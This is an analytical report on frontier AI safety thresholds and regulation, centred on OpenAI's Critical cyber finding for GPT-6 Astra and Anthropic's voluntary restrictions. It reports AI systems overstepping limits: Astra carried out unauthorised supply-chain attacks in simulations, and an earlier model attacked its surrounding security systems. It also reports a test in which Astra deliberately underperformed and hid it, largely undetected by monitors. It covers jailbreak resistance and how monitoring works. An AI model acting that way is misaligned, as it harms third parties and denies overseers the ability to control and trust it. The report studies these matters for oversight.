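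The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold can try to show that the model is no longer among the most advanced. This keeps the rules focused on a few companies, but a model remains just as useful to an attacker after a stronger one exists.

In California, the legislature would have to change the figure. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls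 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

### How companies responded

PPC Land reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU Code, while Meta refused. In November 2025 METR published a template, based mainly on the Code, to help companies write a framework that meets the new requirements. METR (2025) said it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

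On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework has no High or Critical level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law.

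Separate documents make it easier for a regulator to find what a company has done to meet each legal duty, but they may also weaken the company's other commitments. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, so a company has a reason to include only the required commitments there and put stricter ones in another document, where they would be easier to change or break.

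EU enforcement has begun with requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. The Commission can also run its own evaluations, require a company to withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

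Even with more information, the AI Office may still be unable to compare companies' thresholds. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for their biological tests. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as what a company counts as a conclusive test and when it stops testing. Companies could still make different choices, but they would have to disclose them.

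## After a threshold is crossed: the release of GPT-6 Astra

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards, and the requirements are stricter at higher levels. At OpenAI's High level, the company needs suitable security while it builds the model, and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also needs those safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

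Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the danger if the main worry is a malicious customer. It reduces the danger much less if the model can break into well-defended systems, because an employee could misuse the model, a thief could steal it, or it could act without authorisation during training. OpenAI's cybersecurity rules begin to address these risks at the High capability level, where the company must have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

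Google DeepMind also matches its response to the capability level a model reaches. Google must assess the residual risk when a model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, and must also make a safety case when it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

OpenAI's strictest rule applies when a model reaches the Critical level. The company must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no model at that level when it wrote the rule in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra became the first to reach it in September 2026, less than four weeks after the company warned that it might.

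### From High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to Claw Times, OpenAI then began a pilot programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered vetted organisations more permissive models for defensive research, along with $10 million in credits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model before Astra, was also rated High.

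Astra did much better on OpenAI's tests in early August. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. According to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

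OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding, which is consistent with its framework. The company starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and the extra protection that Critical models receive during development also applies to models it forecasts will reach that level.

At the time, OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face incident, in which it says Astra played no part. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both developments as reasons for the company's two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on its largest planned run. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

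Until then, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

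OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, announced the Critical finding on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

### Which condition the evidence supports

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions. The zero-day condition concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, and the end-to-end condition concerns carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI's explanation of its finding closely paraphrased the zero-day condition, and most of its evidence concerns that condition.

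| Evidence | Astra's result | GPT-5.6 Sol's result | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with 41 known flaws | 100% | Lower | Part of the zero-day condition |
| Internal test with 20 newer flaws | Much higher success than Sol, and two unknown flaws found | Lower | Part of the zero-day condition |
| OpenAI's expert assessments of a browser and an operating system | A working attack on each | Not reported | Zero-day condition |
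| Irregular's FrontierCyber | 86 of 226 challenges | 34 of 226 | Zero-day condition, but not against fully hardened targets |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | 59% average success | 27% | End-to-end condition |

ExploitBench alone could not establish either condition, because it shows that Astra can exploit known flaws but not that it can find new ones. OpenAI then built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in the same browser component. These flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so Astra was less likely to be relying on memory. This test also starts from known flaws, but Astra found and used two unknown ones while taking it, which is better evidence for the zero-day condition than its score.

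The expert assessments tested discovery and exploitation together. Staff gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research.

Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. This makes the browser result more convincing, since the final attack worked against the version that ordinary people use. Attacking the operating system took up to 12 hours.

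These successes are strong evidence that Astra can do what the zero-day condition requires on at least two hardened products, but weaker evidence that it can do so on "many" systems. OpenAI has withheld the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders cannot judge how well protected the targets were.

The least favourable evidence came from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of the seven in the hardest group. It found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

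A model that fails in one set-up might succeed with more time or better tools, so Irregular's result does not contradict OpenAI's. But it suggests that Astra could not yet defeat strong defences in every setting, so OpenAI had to interpret "many" fairly loosely to reach its finding. This was cautious, because the looser interpretation brought stricter requirements.

The evidence for the end-to-end condition was weaker. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios, but success in a scenario does not establish that the target was hardened or the strategy novel. On tasks that required avoiding detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. An attack that works on an undefended network might therefore fail on one that security staff are monitoring.

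Another OpenAI test helps explain why the company needed safeguards during development. It contained 22 challenges in the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, and almost all of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. OpenAI says its security does not depend on this software because it has other barriers behind it, but the result shows that Astra could get through some of the outer layers.

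### Release with restricted cyber abilities

OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited what most people could do with its cyber abilities. OpenAI relied on all three arguments its framework describes for why a malicious user will not cause severe harm: the model's dangerous abilities are too hard to draw out, monitors will catch misuse in time, and only trusted people have access.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. On a set of difficult cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This large improvement would not be enough alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The 91.5% refusal rate is for the model without the classifiers that also block dangerous answers in the public product.

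OpenAI tested the model and these other safeguards together. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies then looked for jailbreaks and could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is useful evidence, although attackers will have much longer to search than the testers did.

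OpenAI uses tiers of access for defensive security work. It began with a small group of testers and planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted access programme. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, while individuals verify their identity and must turn on stronger account security.

Astra's responses to cyber requests depend heavily on the user's access tier. With standard access, it completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. An ordinary user could therefore get slightly less of this help from Astra than from the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 5%. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced cyber requests that went beyond the programme's intended scope.

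Tiered access lets defenders find and repair flaws without giving everyone the same tools, but it depends on OpenAI identifying trustworthy users and keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI's threat model includes both stolen accounts and users who split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

On 22 September OpenAI released two smaller models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It treated both as High and gave them the safeguards it had used for the GPT-5.6 models. The stricter response therefore applied only to the model that had reached Critical.

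### The risk that Astra acts without permission

These access rules don't address the danger that Astra itself will attack something without authorisation. To reduce that danger, OpenAI relied on training Astra to respect limits and on monitoring its reasoning and actions. The monitor can stop a conversation, but it runs at the same time as the model, so Astra could do harm before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's developer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

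Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to deliberately do badly on a software test and hide this. The first layer of the production monitor detected the behaviour only 2.1% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. If testers discover that a model has any ability to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's framework requires the argument for those safeguards to hold up despite that ability. OpenAI's argument therefore depended heavily on evidence that Astra was unlikely to misbehave unless told to.

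OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a less reassuring result in tests carried out before the release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulated cyber evaluations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Astra attacked software that other people depend on in 29.2% of the simulations, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

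AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers and used language models to simulate everything outside the model, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. But OpenAI had also run its test without cyber safeguards, and the two tests gave different results on whether Astra behaved better than its predecessor. Astra may have learned to recognise the kind of temptation in OpenAI's test without becoming more restrained in general. On 9 September OpenAI had added a warning to Astra's system card that a lack of failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

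The AISI result means that Astra's release depended more on classifiers and monitors than OpenAI's description of the model's alignment suggested. Those defences might have blocked the attacks, so the result does not show that releasing Astra was a mistake. OpenAI later decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

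### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI slowed Astra's development considerably, but never stopped it completely.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | Paused it immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then allowed it again case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks |
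| Work on Astra below the new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August, with a significant number of workloads still paused on 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back until 28 August |
| Smaller-scale training, and Astra work that met the requirements | Continued it under stricter controls |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still held them back on 1 September |

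It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. OpenAI said in its 1 September announcement that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to make its training systems more secure, so the company might have paused some training even if it had never defined a Critical level. The 7 August order to stop Astra work that fell short of the new requirements was more clearly a response to the threshold.

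Whether OpenAI broke the halt rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, at which point its framework committed it to pausing development. In a post that day, OpenAI said only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On a narrow reading, the duty to halt began with the finding on 1 September, and by then OpenAI had put new safeguards in place.

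That reading would give a company a reason to delay a formal finding. If the halt applied only after that finding, OpenAI could keep training a model it strongly suspected was Critical while it gathered more evidence. The framework partly guards against this by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't explicitly extend the halt to them.

The word "specified" creates a second difficulty. OpenAI can resume development once it has specified what would meet a Critical standard, which might take a day if a short list is enough. Its 7 August announcement already listed isolated testing, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model's weights and universal monitoring. The framework separately requires the safeguards to sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so this is not a complete loophole.

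OpenAI published descriptions of its new safeguards before it announced the finding and released Astra, but it did not publish a Critical standard comparable to its standard for High. The framework's appendix sets out detailed security practices for High models and examples of how to test their safeguards, but has no equivalent for Critical. The August posts describe controls but not how well each must perform. OpenAI may have set those performance levels internally, which the rule allows, but outsiders cannot check whether it did so before work continued.

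In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning to "evolve" the framework, and two weeks later it made the finding under the existing wording. An expectation is weaker than a promise, but the update would have been the natural place to define a Critical standard before the company was under pressure to release a model that needed one.

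OpenAI had a reasonable case for continuing some work. It used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, and it prioritised safety and alignment research when moving work into more secure systems. A total halt could have delayed the research needed to make further development safe. But the rule has no exception for such work. OpenAI could have written one in advance, limited to safety research and small runs.

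Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber concerns, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. OpenAI said the security work had been very costly and had delayed its research. This is good evidence that the company took the threshold seriously, but not that it followed the rule as written, since a reader in 2025 would probably have taken "halt further development" to mean more than pausing the parts that were not yet secure.

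The decision to release Astra followed the framework more closely. OpenAI prepared a report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and company leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI also published a summary of the report and the limitations described above. But the standard still required safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how much risk remained.

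### The test AISI published in December

On 1 December AISI published stronger outside evidence about Astra's abilities in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The paper describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the one that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat in April. AISI built the network in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and did not deliberately include a way to break in.

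EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the other. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In this test, the line between High and Critical coincided with a real difference between the models.

The result supports the end-to-end condition, for which OpenAI's own evidence was thinner. Both Astra models did original security research and compromised the whole network without human help. AISI considered this consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so an attacker who could run the model without safeguards could try repeatedly for little money.

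Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security staff were defending the network.
- An error in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

The lack of defenders matters especially because Irregular had found little improvement in Astra's ability to avoid detection. Because of the extra access, the test did not show whether Astra could have completed the attack from the intended starting point. All the runs used the same network. Astra succeeded in all eleven, which suggests that it could defeat that network reliably, although a model with a true success rate of 76% would do as well about one time in twenty. The runs are not evidence that Astra could defeat many different hardened systems, which the zero-day condition requires.

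The test also does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough for release, because the models ran without them. The test conditions resemble what could happen if someone stole Astra's weights and trained away its refusals. The thief would also avoid OpenAI's monitoring and account checks, so the security protecting the weights would have been the last safeguard OpenAI controlled.

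## Restrictions that no threshold triggered

OpenAI restricted Astra after finding that the model had crossed a published threshold. In other cases in 2026, developers held back models or results even though no threshold appears to have required it. Anthropic kept one model off general sale, delayed the training of another, and joined OpenAI in withholding mathematical results.

### Claude Mythos Preview

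Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. It gave access through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributed the restriction largely to the model's cyber skills. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human direction. Attackers with access to the model could exploit such flaws before defenders had used it to find and repair them.

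Mythos was much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then made this task into a formal test, and Mythos reliably picked out the most exploitable flaws and wrote attacks that used them. The result somewhat overstates the danger, because nearly every successful run used the same two flaws and the test left out the browser's sandbox. Mythos still outperformed earlier models when Anthropic removed those two flaws.

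Anthropic wrote in a footnote that its decision to limit the release "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy has thresholds for known weapons, novel weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all four areas. For novel weapons, it expected the risk to stay low "even if we were to release the model for general availability".

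Anthropic was less sure of its finding on automated research than of its findings in other areas. Mythos had improved faster than the earlier trend, and staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times more than that to double the overall pace of progress. It found that Mythos was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Even if Anthropic had found that Mythos crossed the threshold, this would not have led directly to a limited release, because its planned response at that threshold does not include one.

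OpenAI would have found it harder to leave such a model unclassified, since its Critical cyber threshold describes almost the same abilities. Yet Anthropic, which had no cyber threshold, restricted Mythos Preview more tightly than OpenAI restricted Astra, a model OpenAI had rated Critical. Timing explains part of the difference. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it was still developing the safeguards it wanted for general release. OpenAI released Astra five months later, with filters that blocked dangerous requests. Still, the comparison suggests that a company's written thresholds are a poor guide to how cautious it will be with a particular model.

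In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz called the model the first since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. OpenAI did not know what effects GPT-2 would have and delayed it as a general precaution. Anthropic had working attacks as evidence, so its decision was easier to justify, even without a rule requiring it.

### The pauses of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced further restrictions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described them as voluntary first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. The three main ones apply at different stages:

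- **Training:** Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.
- **Release:** It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.
- **Research:** As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

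Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. This resembles an if-then commitment, except that the company set the condition internally and announced the delay afterwards. The release pause also seems to go beyond the written policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promises classifiers at least as robust as the company's first version, but Amodei said the current ones fell short of what more capable models need.

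The six-week training delay will probably do little to slow progress towards dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing these capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is on hold, and by January researchers may have better methods to use in it.

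The 14-day wait could matter more because it applies to each new frontier model. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI automated more and more of AI development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. The group expects this to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

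These estimates measure only lost time. Six weeks of security work could still prevent a theft, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell how much the work achieved, or easily confirm that the delay changed the company's plans. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, including METR staff, may also be able to check.

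Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have welcomed the caution or reacted to something else, so the rise does not show that the delay did the company little harm. It does suggest that Anthropic has not yet had to maintain a voluntary restriction over its shareholders' objections.

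### The cryptography findings

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

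The companies told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a capability threshold or either company's safety framework.

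Anthropic's policy has no threshold for this kind of result. A mathematical discovery might contribute to automated research or to one of the other listed dangers, but a weakness in cryptography does not meet any of the four definitions by itself.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds come closer to applying. A model that finds usable cryptographic weaknesses could remove a bottleneck for attackers, which would qualify it as High. It is less clear whether it would qualify as Critical. The zero-day condition concerns flaws in particular systems, whereas a mathematical weakness belongs to an algorithm that many systems use. The end-to-end condition requires a complete attack, which may not exist yet. Critical is also OpenAI's highest level, so if the unreleased model had already reached it, no further discovery could have moved it higher.

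Google defines its cyber threshold by the harm a model would add, so the threshold might cover such a result. Google would have to estimate how much the discovery increased expected harm from high-impact attacks, which would be difficult before anyone knew how to exploit it.

Thresholds based on reliable performance can also miss rare discoveries. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a serious weakness on each attempt. It would look incapable on an ordinary test, but 1,000 independent attempts would give it about a 63% chance of at least one success. One success is enough, because people can then copy and reuse the result.

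Someone who learned the discovered method might be able to use it without access to the AI that found it, so protecting the model's weights would not be enough. Safety frameworks mainly attach safeguards to models, but here the companies also had to protect information.

A company could write a threshold for this case, such as a model finding a previously unknown weakness in widely used cryptography. Both companies already test for cryptographic ability, and experts could check the result. But announcing that a model had crossed such a threshold would alert attackers that a weakness existed, perhaps before defenders were ready. A workable rule would have to require immediate safeguards and a private report to the government, but allow the company to delay any public announcement.

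### Discretion compared with rules

Discretion lets a company respond to dangers that its thresholds don't cover. It also lets the company act without a long argument about whether a model meets a definition. Anthropic could restrict Mythos because of the attacks it had seen, without first deciding whether they affected enough systems to count as "many".

On 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos, Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it. In the current version of the policy, the company adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer in cases that its specific commitments do not cover.

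Surprise only partly explains why Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic published three more versions of the policy in the three months after the Mythos announcement without adding one. OpenAI already had cyber thresholds, so the danger could have been foreseen. Anthropic may have thought that cyberattacks did not fit a policy about the most extreme catastrophes, or that a fixed list would be too rigid. Either way, by July it was choosing to rely on discretion for a danger it knew about.

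This makes Anthropic's behaviour hard to predict. Before April, a software company could not have learned from Anthropic's policy that a model like Mythos would go to defenders first, and it still cannot tell from the policy whether the next such model will. The conditions for ending the restrictions are also vague.

| Restriction | What would end it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos Preview | No fixed condition, though Anthropic was developing safeguards for general release | Whether the model is on general sale |
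| Delay in pretraining | Enough progress on safety and security by January, in Anthropic's judgement | Little, without access to the company's training records |
| Pause in general releases | Better misuse classifiers | Whether new models appear, but not whether the classifiers are good enough |
| Wait before research use | 14 days | Little, without access to internal use |
| Withheld cryptographic methods | No stated condition | Whether the companies publish them |

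If Anthropic ended one of these restrictions early, outsiders could criticise the decision but could not cite a published rule that the company had broken. Critics of OpenAI's handling of Astra could at least compare it with the text of the company's halt rule, though that rule was ambiguous.

Competition could also lead a company to end a voluntary restriction. If a rival released a model as capable as the one Anthropic was holding back, the restriction would prevent less harm and lose Anthropic more business. OpenAI's framework sets conditions for weakening required safeguards because of a rival, including a public acknowledgement, but a company can drop a purely voluntary restriction without any such procedure. Companies can also drop written commitments, as Anthropic did when it removed its earlier promise to pause even if rivals did not, but that change was public and Anthropic had to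 explain it.

Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says that those companies become much more interested in it. This could make voluntary restraint less fragile, although it works best for practices that outsiders can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to race as well. He also thinks that the company only sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage for safety. The public restrictions don't show how often it does, because a company has little reason to announce the times it considered holding back and decided against it.

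Amodei proposes going beyond voluntary action by letting governments block training or deployment when a model presents an unacceptable risk. He favours doing this when models reach capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving governments this power but would rather slow progress by limiting the computation companies can use for AI research. Given the current state of risk assessment, he expects that disputes over whether a particular model is too risky will be unavoidable. A law would therefore still leave room for discretion, but it could give the decision to someone who does not profit from the release.

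Anthropic's policy already contains a weaker way to turn voluntary restrictions into commitments. If the company describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep its practices in line with that description or track and report noteworthy changes. This rule would cover the release pause and the 14-day wait if Anthropic described them in its next report. Anthropic could still end them, and the public might not find out until the following report.

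## How and why thresholds have been revised

Companies can rewrite their published thresholds. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. OpenAI has issued two versions of its framework and is working on a third, and Google DeepMind has issued at least four. Some revisions correct a mistake or replace vague wording, others reduce what a company has to do when a model becomes dangerous, and a single revision can do both.

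### Anthropic's changes

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model capable of autonomous replication (copying itself and continuing to run without human help) would have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which triggers further testing and faster work on stronger safeguards but does not require Anthropic to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought abilities at this level needed ASL-3 protection. Its changelog does not include the analysis behind that conclusion.

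In the same update, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each set beforehand. The new rule was stricter in one way, because the company had to argue that a model was safe enough instead of waiting for it to pass a test for dangerous capabilities. But outsiders lost a fixed standard, and had to judge the quality of Anthropic's argument instead of checking whether a model had passed a named test.

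Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, and in March 2025 it split this into two levels, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and one for the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. The company wanted to clarify which thresholds would require more than ASL-3 safeguards. This was an improvement, since the two abilities differ greatly.

Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built a model at the current one. It argued that dangerous abilities do not emerge in clearly defined groups, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new approach may be more practical, but the old promise required the company to write its next tests before it had a model that might fail them.

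Anthropic made the largest revision in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. The new version removed that language and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

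Williams and Freund describe several other changes in the same rewrite:

- Security strong enough to stop theft by state-level attackers became a recommendation for the industry, where it had been a future requirement for Anthropic.
- One threshold for AI research replaced the two levels. Anthropic no longer had to write a case about misalignment when a model could automate an entry-level researcher's job.
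- Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the list of risks. Anthropic gave no reason, though Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe.
- Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems became a new category.

Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. By 2 April 2026 it had met two of them, both early steps. It had launched a set of ambitious security projects, which is easier than achieving the security they aim for, and finished an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards.

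In May 2026 Anthropic redefined its higher biological threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025 the threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It now covers models that let a well-resourced team do without a world-leading specialist. The new threshold is easier to reach in that the team can be much smaller than a state programme, but harder in that the model has to supply much rarer expertise.

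### What OpenAI removed and later brought back

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's four levels to two, removing Low and Medium so that each remaining level would correspond to a specific commitment. OpenAI could already release models rated Low or Medium under the old framework, so removing those levels changed little about what the company had to do.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had still helped people think about how capable models were. The public could see a model move from Low to Medium before it reached High when there were four levels. With only two, a model just below High gets the same result as one far below it, and readers have to look at the test scores to tell them apart.

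OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Nuclear and radiological risks became a research category with no High or Critical level. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI did not explain which of these criteria the excluded risks failed to meet.

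They also found that OpenAI's 2023 framework had included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, and that OpenAI had acknowledged its list was almost certainly incomplete. When they assessed the newer frameworks, no company scored above 10% for commitments to look for unknown risks.

Both risks that OpenAI removed in 2025 reappear in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published separately in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI explains that much of the necessary expertise is classified, that materials are hard to obtain, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This is a much better explanation than the five criteria alone. For manipulation, it argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. OpenAI has still not set capability levels for either risk. However, the framework has a tier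 below its equivalents of High and Critical, so OpenAI has restored part of the scale it removed.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, and Astra reached that level before the company had done so. By 18 August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said that day that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and covered safeguards throughout training.

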